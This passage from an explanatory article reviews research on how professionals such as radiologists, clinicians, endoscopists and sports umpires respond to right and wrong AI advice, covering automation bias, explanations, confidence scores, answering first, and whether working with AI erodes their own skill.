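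The radiologists had advice on every mammogram, so the table compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice. If a beginner would have classified 60% correctly without advice, right advice raised that by about 20 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by about 40. Some of the mistakes may not have mattered much. Dratsch and colleagues required the exact category, but *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* treats categories 1 and 2 as equivalent because both mean that the finding is benign.

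In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease explained each patient's breathing failure. Without AI advice, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Ordinary AI predictions raised that by 2.9 percentage points. Predictions from models that the researchers had deliberately biased lowered it by 11.3 points, mostly because clinicians diagnosed conditions that the patients didn't have. This was an online survey, and half of its participants were 34 or younger, so it may not reflect how senior doctors behave on a ward.

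Doctors who have studied AI can also be misled. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

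Doctors given the faulty recommendations scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their first choice of diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the others. These averages appear to cover all six cases. If the harm was limited to the three cases with faulty recommendations, the gap in those cases was about twice as large, or almost 30 percentage points for the first choice of diagnosis.

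Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so we can't tell whether it helped. But awareness of automation bias, which Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is meant to ensure, is not enough by itself.

Studies that plant mistakes in AI advice don't show how much harm a working model does. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without a real model. Of 5,264 readings made with the model, 477 changed from wrong to right and 32 became less accurate. The researchers attributed 12 of those 32 (0.2% of all readings with the model) to the pathologist adopting the model's mistake.

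That is good news for patients, but it doesn't show that the pathologists were good at spotting mistakes. To judge that, we would need to know how often the model gave wrong advice when the pathologist would otherwise have been right. If that happened in 200 readings, adopting 12 of the mistakes would mean the pathologists caught nearly all of them, but if it happened in only 20, they missed more than half.

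The same reasoning applies to the mammograms. With 30% of the advice wrong, the beginners' figures imply that they classified about 62% correctly overall. If only 2% of the advice had been wrong and the beginners had been just as easy to mislead, they would have scored 78.5%. A hospital could be pleased with that score and not know that its staff were missing most of the system's mistakes.

### How far experience protects

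In Dratsch and colleagues' study, more experienced radiologists were less affected by wrong AI advice, but even the very experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong when the advice was wrong. That group had only five people, with more than 15 years' experience on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

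Experience seems to have protected readers better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, and some of the AI's findings were false alarms, such as a harmless widening at the start of an artery. Inexperienced readers called the scans with false alarms unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven with it. The figure fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. This is a cleaner test than the mammogram study because it compared the same readers on the same scans. However, it had only nine readers, so one unusually careful, very experienced reader could account for much of the difference.

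Experienced people may resist bad advice partly because they take less notice of advice in general. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that suggestions from language models helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. The specialists may have already known the answers, or may have ignored good suggestions.

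Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed how people responded to right and wrong AI advice in two trivia tournaments. The 23 players, who were experienced competitors but not professionals at work, formed nine teams, each with two AI systems as teammates. On some questions, a team first agreed on an answer, then saw each system's answer, confidence score and explanation, and then gave a final answer. Some of the most knowledgeable teams ignored right answers from the AI systems, and some of the least knowledgeable accepted wrong ones. Teams with a middling level of knowledge struck the best balance between these two errors.

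### Why wrong advice gets through

People tend to adjust too little from the first answer they encounter, which psychologists call anchoring. A radiologist who sees a suggested category before examining a mammogram may therefore stay too close to it when it is wrong. The anchor can also be the expert's own answer. In the trivia tournaments, when one system repeated a team's wrong first answer and the other gave the right one, teams failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time, apparently because the agreement made them surer of their mistake.

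Checking also takes time. The doctors in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per written case, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. The radiologists in the mammogram study read faster as the experiment went on, possibly because they had more practice or were checking less carefully. Neither experiment compared time limits, so they don't show how much worse people would do in a hurry.

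Mistakes are harder to catch when they are rare, even for an expert with good instincts. Suppose an expert doubts 70% of a model's wrong recommendations and 10% of its right ones. If the model is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases, the expert will have 14 justified doubts and 98 unjustified ones. Seven in eight doubts will be false alarms, so the expert may reasonably learn to ignore them. If the model is wrong in 300 cases instead, the expert will have 210 justified doubts and 70 unjustified ones.

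If all mistakes were equally bad, it would be right to ignore doubts about the better model, because overriding it in all 112 doubtful cases would correct 14 decisions and make 98 correct ones wrong. Overriding it would be better than ignoring the doubts only if missing a tumour did more than seven times as much harm as a false alarm. Getting a second opinion on the doubtful cases would usually be better than either policy. Experiments in which a third or a half of the advice is wrong can't show how people behave when mistakes are this rare.

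Language models may make wrong advice even harder to notice, since they can write wrong answers as smoothly as right ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern that the studies it reviewed had not tested directly. A direct test would give some doctors a wrong diagnosis in confident prose and others the same diagnosis in hesitant prose.

Professional advice is seldom much quicker to check than to work out. To check a diagnosis of pneumonia, for example, a doctor has to look at the X-ray and read the notes, which is most of the work of making the diagnosis. An expert who wants to save time by using an AI model therefore usually has to take some of its advice on trust.

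### When explanations help

*In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld (2024), argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the model's answer, and that understanding how the model reached the answer is not enough. Fok and Weld also think that most decisions don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation, which would account for the many experiments in which explanations made little difference.

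Mazes are an exception because tracing a drawn route is easier than finding one. In experiments by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), online participants relied less on the AI's wrong answers to difficult mazes when the explanation made the answers easy to check.

Jabbour and colleagues' explanations instead highlighted the areas of the X-ray that had most influenced the model. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model trained to predict age, which the researchers presented as a pneumonia detector. Its explanations highlighted the collarbones and spine instead of the lungs. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice the fault and stop relying on the model.

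The explanations mostly didn't help clinicians notice the biased models' wrong advice. The biased models lowered accuracy by 9.1 points with explanations and 11.3 points without them. That difference could be due to chance, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse with explanations to 7.2 points better, so they may have helped a little. An explanation that highlights the spine gives the clinician a reason to distrust the model, but it doesn't show whether the patient has pneumonia. The clinician still has to make that diagnosis with the model's answer already on the screen.

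*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% when highlighting was added to explain the predictions. The gain from adding explanations was small and not statistically significant.

Written explanations may be more promising. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some had no help, while others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help and 7.2 points more accurate than those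 who saw a single diagnosis.

However, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers. It was right in 80% of cases with the reasoning, compared with 75% for the single diagnosis and 65% for the first diagnosis on the list. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three outputs were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. They note that this comparison leaves out the cases where the format could matter most. In another analysis, which adjusted for whether the output was correct, the reasoning still had an advantage. So the format may have helped, but the experiment doesn't clearly separate its effect from that of more accurate advice.

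When the first diagnosis in the list of five was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, compared with about 25% to 31% for the other formats, even though a list might be expected to keep them open to alternatives. The three formats were wrong about different cases, which may explain part of the gap. Radiologists followed the advice about as often when its explanation was incorrect as when it was correct, which suggests they weren't using the explanation to check the answer.

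Links to sources look like the kind of explanation that Fok and Weld recommend, because a doctor can read the source. In their study of the dermatology assistant CORA, Chanda and colleagues asked doctors whether each source supported the assistant's answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was right. The table covers the cases in which either the doctor's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both:

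| Doctor's view of the sources | CORA right: doctor switched | CORA wrong: doctor held firm |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a source seemed to support a wrong answer from CORA, doctors abandoned their own right answer about two-thirds of the time. They had reason to give weight to the sources, because CORA was right in 121 of the 144 disagreements (84%) where a source seemed to support its answer, and in 50 of the 75 (67%) where none did. But they treated the unsupported answers as if most were wrong, although CORA was right about twice as often as they were in those cases. They ended up with 40 right answers in the 75 cases and would have had 50 if they had always followed CORA.

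Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad sources at random. A doctor who was already starting to agree with CORA's answer may have judged its sources more favourably, so the sources may not have caused all of the difference. The table also contains only 48 cases in which a doctor could have resisted a wrong answer.

### Confidence scores

In the RSNA release, Thomas Dratsch suggests showing experts how likely the model is to be right, as a safeguard. These confidence scores need to be calibrated, so that answers with a score of 90% are right about 90% of the time.

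The trivia systems' confidence scores were not well calibrated. One system gave 90% confidence to Willy Wonka as the answer to a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, but the correct answer was Christ. On another question, one system gave 93% confidence to a wrong answer and the other gave 87% to the right one. Different people had built the systems, so their scores weren't directly comparable. When teams revised an answer because of the confidence scores, they were right only 52.3% of the time.

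Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) had more success with a warning that didn't depend on the model's own confidence. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, a red, yellow or green light and a rating averaged from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

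This is one of the few remedies tested on professionals given wrong advice, and it worked. It might work less well in a clinic, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves, which gave the other three models a good chance of detecting them. Other models may also make the mistakes that ChatGPT makes on its own, and then the doctor would see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis. The doctors also got the general accuracy figure and the case-by-case rating together, so it's unclear from the trial which of them helped.

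### Answering first

An expert who commits to an answer before seeing the model's has something to compare it with. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested this and other ways of making people think before they accept advice. Online participants who used these designs followed wrong advice less often than those who simply saw the advice with an explanation, but they liked the designs less.

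Professionals who answer before seeing the advice still make mistakes. The dermatology doctors all answered first, yet they switched from a right answer to CORA's wrong one in 17 of 48 cases. The trivia teams did better, keeping 98% of their right answers, although they didn't always recognise a system's right answer when their own was wrong. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so we can't tell how much answering first helped.

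Giving a first answer before seeing the AI's advice probably helps most when the expert is better than the model, because it makes people more likely to keep their answer, whether it is right or wrong. CORA alone was right in 171 cases and the doctor alone in 48, so doctors had much more to lose by keeping their own answers than by accepting CORA's.

Doctors can think through a case before seeing the AI's answer and still benefit from it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI gave either the first opinion or the second. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. Recording the doctor's first answer also provides information needed for an override log, so it may be worth the extra time even if it catches few mistakes.

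### Models that sometimes stay silent

A model that withholds its least reliable advice leaves the expert with fewer mistakes to catch. Suppose a model would be right in 80 of 100 cases, but it withholds its recommendations in 20 of the 100, including 12 that would have been wrong. Of the remaining 80 recommendations, 72 are right, so its accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. The expert loses eight good recommendations and still has eight bad ones to catch, and may be less suspicious than before.

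Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied how people react to an AI model that sometimes withholds advice. Their 455 online participants answered questions about personal finance. The researchers classed as experts the roughly one in four participants who rated their own financial skills most highly. One group received advice on every question. The other was told that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and received no advice on two of the eight questions.

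On the last two questions, where everyone got advice, self-rated experts accepted it 53.3% of the time if the AI had sometimes given no advice on earlier questions, and 38.2% of the time if it had always given advice. Other participants accepted it slightly less often if the AI had sometimes given none (68.1%, compared with 73.4%). Among self-rated experts whose first answer was wrong, acceptance began at about the same level in both groups, then fell from 56.7% to 41.4% in the group that always got advice. Getting advice only some of the time seems to have kept these experts willing to accept it.

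Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that constant advice is tiring to evaluate. Self-rated experts reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes gave no advice, but the researchers estimate that this reduced effort accounted for only about two percentage points of the difference in acceptance.

The experiment can't show whether withholding some advice helps people notice mistakes, because all the advice was right and the researchers chose at random when to withhold it. But it does suggest a risk that experts who become more willing to accept a selective model's advice will also accept more of its remaining mistakes.

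An AI that stays silent when it lacks evidence could also leave professionals without help much of the time. CORA searches until it rates its evidence as sufficient, which happened on only 45.5% of the 4,855 questions in its main test set. A version that answered only those questions would leave doctors without help on the other 54.5%.

### Splitting advice by source

A model that uses several kinds of information can show a separate prediction based on each. In theory, experts will look more closely when these predictions disagree. Mishra and colleagues tested this in their used-car study, where some members of the public saw one prediction based on the photographs and another based on the specifications.

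Seeing the two verdicts agree reassured people, so they followed right advice more often (80.0%, up from 70.8%) but caught wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). Seeing them disagree changed almost nothing.

The researchers had chosen the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the other two agreed. The participants couldn't have known this, and in many real systems agreement probably is a good sign. It was a good sign in the trivia tournaments, where teams that revised their answers because the systems agreed were always right. But those systems had different builders. All the verdicts on the cars came from the same model, so they could share the same mistake.

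Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they disagree, and telling people what the disagreement means for the system's reliability. That would remove the false reassurance, but someone would first have to check that disagreement predicts mistakes.

### Accepting part of a recommendation

Most of these experiments measure whether people followed the advice, but professionals often do something in between. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Venkatesh Sivaraman and colleagues (2023) watched 24 intensive care clinicians make treatment decisions for real sepsis cases with recommendations from an AI system. Some clinicians ignored the system and some trusted it, but often they followed one part of a recommendation and rejected or delayed another, which the researchers call negotiation. Explanations generally made the clinicians more confident in the AI, but they still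 didn't do everything it recommended.

Suppose a doctor plans to give a patient neither fluid nor a vasopressor, but a system recommends a litre of fluid and a low dose of a vasopressor. The doctor then gives the recommended dose of the vasopressor and half a litre of fluid. A yes-or-no measure would probably record an override. The weight of advice would be 1 for the vasopressor and 0.5 for the fluid, which describes the decision more accurately. A yes-or-no measure would have the same problem with the AI Consult warnings that Kenyan clinical officers partly followed.

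A doctor who accepts only part of a recommendation may have caught a mistake, recognising that the fluid would harm this patient and the drug would not. Or the doctor may be unable to tell whether the advice is right, and compromise by giving half of a harmful dose. Researchers could distinguish the two by planting an error in one part of a recommendation and seeing whether doctors change that part more than the others. To run the same test on corner kicks, an analyst could take a sensible setup, move one defender to a bad position, and see whether coaches move that player back or make small changes everywhere.

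### Two coaches and ChatGPT

Coaches have begun to get advice from chatbots as well as from specialised systems, but the public evidence is anecdotal. Laura Harvey, the coach of Seattle Reign in the American women's league, said she asked ChatGPT which formation to use against the league's other teams. She said that she and her staff examined a formation it suggested before they used it. A former executive of the Russian club Sochi accused its former coach, Robert Moreno, of relying on ChatGPT, but Moreno denies it.

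One of these is a coach's account of her own work and the other is a contested accusation, so neither shows how coaches usually treat a chatbot's advice or whether the advice was good. Harvey's staff had time to study the suggestion, unlike a manager choosing a substitute during a match. But people who study an idea they already like may look mainly for reasons to go ahead. The suggestions her staff examined and rejected would be better evidence of how well they check.

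## Does working with a model weaken the skill needed to check it?

The most experienced radiologists in the mammogram study resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners did, but they had trained before AI was common. A doctor who works with a model every day may slowly lose that skill, which researchers call deskilling, and one who trains with a model may never acquire it.

Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a doctor accepts all its right advice and catches six of its ten mistakes. Together they make 96 right decisions. Five years later, a better model is right in 94 cases, but the doctor is out of practice and catches only one of its six mistakes, so the total falls to 95.

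Most studies of deskilling measure how well people do the whole task without the model, rather than how many of its mistakes they catch. The two skills are related, since a doctor who can't find a growth alone is unlikely to notice when a model misses it.

### Polish endoscopists on days without AI

An endoscopist examines the large bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination. A standard measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

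Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, on days when it was off, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

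Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the software and were less motivated and focused without it. That seems more likely than a loss of knowledge, because doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience are unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like.

But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so the rate might have fallen even without it. Poland suspended its national screening programme on January 1, 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Adjusting for age and sex made little difference, but the records did not include the reason for the examination in more than a third of cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists seasonal variation as another possible cause.

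Another reason for doubt is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the software switched on, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided a few months earlier. In randomised trials, such software raised the rate by about eight percentage points on average. With similar patients and a similar benefit, the rate should have been about 36%. Either the doctors had become less attentive even when they had help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. A difference in patients would also explain some of the fall on days without AI.

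The doctors may also have missed mainly the less dangerous growths, since they found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in both periods. But advanced adenomas are rare enough that a modest change might not have shown up in the study.

If the loss is real, it also affects how researchers should read trials of AI. Budzyń and colleagues point out that the doctors performing unaided colonoscopies in those trials may use the software at other times. In the Polish data, AI appears to add 2.9 points compared with unaided work from the same months, but the doctors had done better before AI was introduced.

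### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp, or growth, at least 5 mm across:

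| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. Once it was gone, their detection rate, adjusted for differences between patients, was about the same as at the start. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed at any stage.

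These results don't rule out a loss like the one in Poland. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval is compatible with a fall to about 23% after AI. The Norwegian measure also left out polyps smaller than 5 mm, and the adenomas that the Polish doctors missed could have been mostly small.

Another difference is that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian clinics had removed it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear after doctors stop using the software.

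A Japanese study makes that explanation less convincing. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura and colleagues (2025) studied a centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms, so colonoscopies with and without it continued side by side, as in Poland. Over three years and 4,712 colonoscopies, the detection rate without AI did not decline. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that the study covered 53 endoscopists, and that those with high detection rates at the start kept improving even without AI.

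However, doctors can improve a good deal in three years through ordinary practice, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI. The same problem affects the Norwegian beginners, whose last stage came an average of about 17 months after their first. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better on their own than those who had trained without it, but the study included only six doctors.

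### Baseball umpires with an earpiece

The strongest evidence that people lose skill comes from baseball, where each call can be checked against tracking data. Cho (2024), in *Essays on Human Capital*, studied minor-league umpires who received ball and strike calls from a camera system through an earpiece. They still announced the calls and could overrule obvious mistakes. Some of these umpires later worked without the system, and Cho compared them with umpires who had never used it.

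Umpires' accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points with the system. After they lost it, their accuracy was 2.0 points lower than before they first used it, and 3.7 points lower on pitches that were hard to judge. Umpires who had used it for a full season were 3.6 points below their old level in their first game without it, and still 1.0 point below at the end of the next season.

In 2023, the top minor leagues used the system only from Tuesday to Thursday, so the schedule largely determined how many assisted games an umpire had just worked. One assisted game lowered later accuracy by 0.3 points, and two or three in a row lowered it by 1.0 to 1.2 points. This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison because the umpires didn't choose how much help they got.

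Lack of practice seems to explain only part of the loss. The minor leagues cancelled their 2020 season because of the pandemic, and in the first month back their umpires were 0.8 points less accurate relative to major-league umpires, who had worked a shortened season. A year away seems to have reduced accuracy less than a season of repeating a machine's calls, though the two estimates cover different periods.

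The umpires may also have grown used to a different strike zone, since assisted games from July 2021 used one that was wider and shorter than normal. An umpire who kept applying it in other games would appear less accurate without having become worse at seeing the ball. But Cho found that umpires who had used the system also had more of their calls overturned at first base, where the strike zone doesn't matter. That suggests a broader loss of skill or attention.

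The most skilled umpires lost the most, 4.7 points compared with 0.9 for the least skilled. Detection in Poland also fell furthest at the centres where it had been highest. Some of this may be regression to the mean, in which unusually good scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

### What Go and chess players learned

Professional Go players got better after programs overtook them. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and after the program's own choice, and treated a smaller gap between the two as a better decision.

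The players' decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Shin and colleagues also looked for moves that nobody had played before in the same sequence. These became more common and more closely associated with good decisions. Move 37, which commentators had found strange, may have encouraged players to try unfamiliar ideas, but the study can't isolate the effect of one move.

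The quality score came from a program similar to those the players had studied, so players could raise their scores by imitating a program. This would be a serious flaw in a study of cancer treatment, but it matters less in Go, where the programs had proved their strength by winning. It is hard to tell how much the players improved by understanding the game better and how much by memorising moves. A professional can memorise a program's opening moves, but this doesn't help in a position they haven't seen the program play.

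Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether chess grandmasters could learn ideas from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that had mastered the game only by playing against itself. AlphaZero represents each position internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers treated a concept as a weighted combination of those numbers. They looked for combinations that scored higher along the line of play AlphaZero chose than along the lines it rejected.

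Many such combinations would be useless to a person, so Schut and colleagues trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each concept. They kept a concept only if the weaker version then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. They also removed concepts that human games already expressed well.

Four top grandmasters then tried to find the best move in positions illustrating the remaining concepts. Next they saw AlphaZero's moves for those positions and the continuations it had calculated. Finally, they tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better in the final test than in the first.

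The study had only four players and no comparison group that practised without the lesson, so it can't show how much of the gain came from AlphaZero. The second set of positions might have been easier, or the players might have become used to this type of puzzle. The test also doesn't show whether they won more games afterwards. The improvement is still encouraging, because the players hadn't seen the second set of positions before and so couldn't have memorised AlphaZero's answers.

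### How review changes the person being reviewed

From 2006, tennis players at many tournaments could challenge an umpire's line call, and the Hawk-Eye camera system then publicly settled whether the ball was in or out. Some tournaments had already used Hawk-Eye to record where balls landed before they allowed challenges. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) could therefore compare the accuracy of umpires' original calls with and without the prospect of review, using 698 men's matches.

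Review made umpires more likely to call close balls in, which changed the kinds of mistake they made. Their error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%, on balls that landed up to 20 mm out, and fell by an estimated 4.1 points on balls that landed up to 20 mm inside the line.

Almog and colleagues think umpires were avoiding mistaken "out" calls because these are more awkward to correct. If Hawk-Eye reverses an "in" call during a rally, the point is over. A mistaken "out" call has already stopped play, so the chair umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may argue about that decision.

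Psychologists distinguish sensitivity, the ability to tell two things apart, from the criterion, the amount of evidence a person needs before giving one answer instead of the other. The tennis umpires' criterion clearly seems to have moved. Their sensitivity may not have changed much, since the overall error rate within 100 mm of the line fell by only 1.1 points, which could be chance. Umpires showed no general sign of taking less care because a machine would correct them, but their error rate on the closest serves rose by 7.3 points.

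The researchers couldn't assign review at random. In the tournaments observed both with and without it, the shift towards "in" calls was smaller and could have been due to chance. Within matches, however, umpires became less likely to make the kind of mistake Hawk-Eye had just reversed, which supports the idea that they were responding to review.

The evidence from baseball's new challenge system is similar. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, found that in 2026 umpires moved the edges of their strike zone towards the automated one by more than earlier seasons' trend would predict. Their consistency mostly followed its existing trend. After a call was reversed, umpires adjusted their calls near that edge of the zone, but the adjustment did not reliably last until the next game. Major League Baseball also changed the official definition of the zone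 that year, so review may not explain the whole shift.

An umpire calls around 150 pitches in a typical game, and players' challenges publicly correct only about two of those calls. Lee and colleagues counted about four challenges a game, of which 53.6% succeeded.

A similar change could happen at a hospital that scores its doctors' overrides. If managers question every override that proves wrong but never review the wrong advice that doctors accepted, doctors will learn to override less often. The hospital would then record fewer bad overrides even if its doctors were no better at recognising wrong advice.

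### When people see the answer

The clearest loss of skill was among umpires who heard the answer before they made a call. The grandmasters had to choose a move before they saw AlphaZero's, and Go professionals can study a program between games and then play without it. Working out an answer first gives people practice, and comparing it with the model's shows them where they went wrong.

Timing can't be the whole explanation, because the Norwegian and Japanese doctors saw the AI's marks during the examination and showed no clear loss. One difference from umpiring is that the software did less of the work. An endoscopist still has to steer the camera and inspect the bowel, while an umpire with an earpiece can just repeat the call he hears.

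Keeping the skill also depends on feedback. A Go program can evaluate every move soon after a game. An endoscopist can learn from a laboratory whether a growth was an adenoma, but will not learn about a growth that nobody saw unless a cancer appears, perhaps years later. AI could fill some of that gap by marking growths the doctor has overlooked, but the doctor will learn from this only by searching first and noticing which marks were unexpected.

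Professional players also have a stronger reason than doctors to keep their skill, since they can't consult a program during a match. A doctor who expects to keep having the software has less to gain from practising without it, and may be more prone to automation bias when using it.

Go and chess players were also learning from programs that had proved far stronger than they were. A coach could copy the grandmasters' lesson by drawing a defence for a recorded corner kick and then comparing it with TacticAI's version. But no one knows whether TacticAI's setups prevent more shots, so the coach could be learning TacticAI's mistakes.

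### What a trial of skill would have to measure

A randomised trial would need to assign professionals, not just patients, to different ways of working. One group of endoscopists could work without AI, a second could see its marks during the examination, and a third could see them only after completing their own search. The researchers would then need to measure:

- how well each doctor works unaided before the trial, at intervals during it, and for several months after the AI is gone
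- sensitivity and criterion separately, so that a greater willingness to call something suspicious doesn't pass for skill
- how many of the model's mistakes each doctor catches, including missed growths and false alarms that the researchers have planted
- what happens to patients

Recorded examinations with known answers would be the best way to test the doctors, because everyone could judge the same cases and a change in the waiting list couldn't affect the result. Each test would need new recordings, because doctors might remember the answers to old ones. The researchers would still need results from live work, since people may concentrate harder in a test than they do routinely.

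A trial comparing two groups using only live examinations would need about 810 colonoscopies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 28% to 22%. It would need about 7,700 in each to detect a fall to 26%. These numbers are too low, because results from the same doctor tend to be similar. Adding patients wouldn't solve that problem if the trial had only 13 or 19 doctors.

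The trial should follow trainees separately and for several years. A trainee's skill can rise throughout and still end up lower than it would have been without AI, and researchers can detect this only by comparing trainees who use AI with those who don't. Trainees who don't use it will be harder to find as the software spreads. Hospitals that are still introducing it could randomly choose which doctors get it first, and test everyone's unaided skill before installing it.
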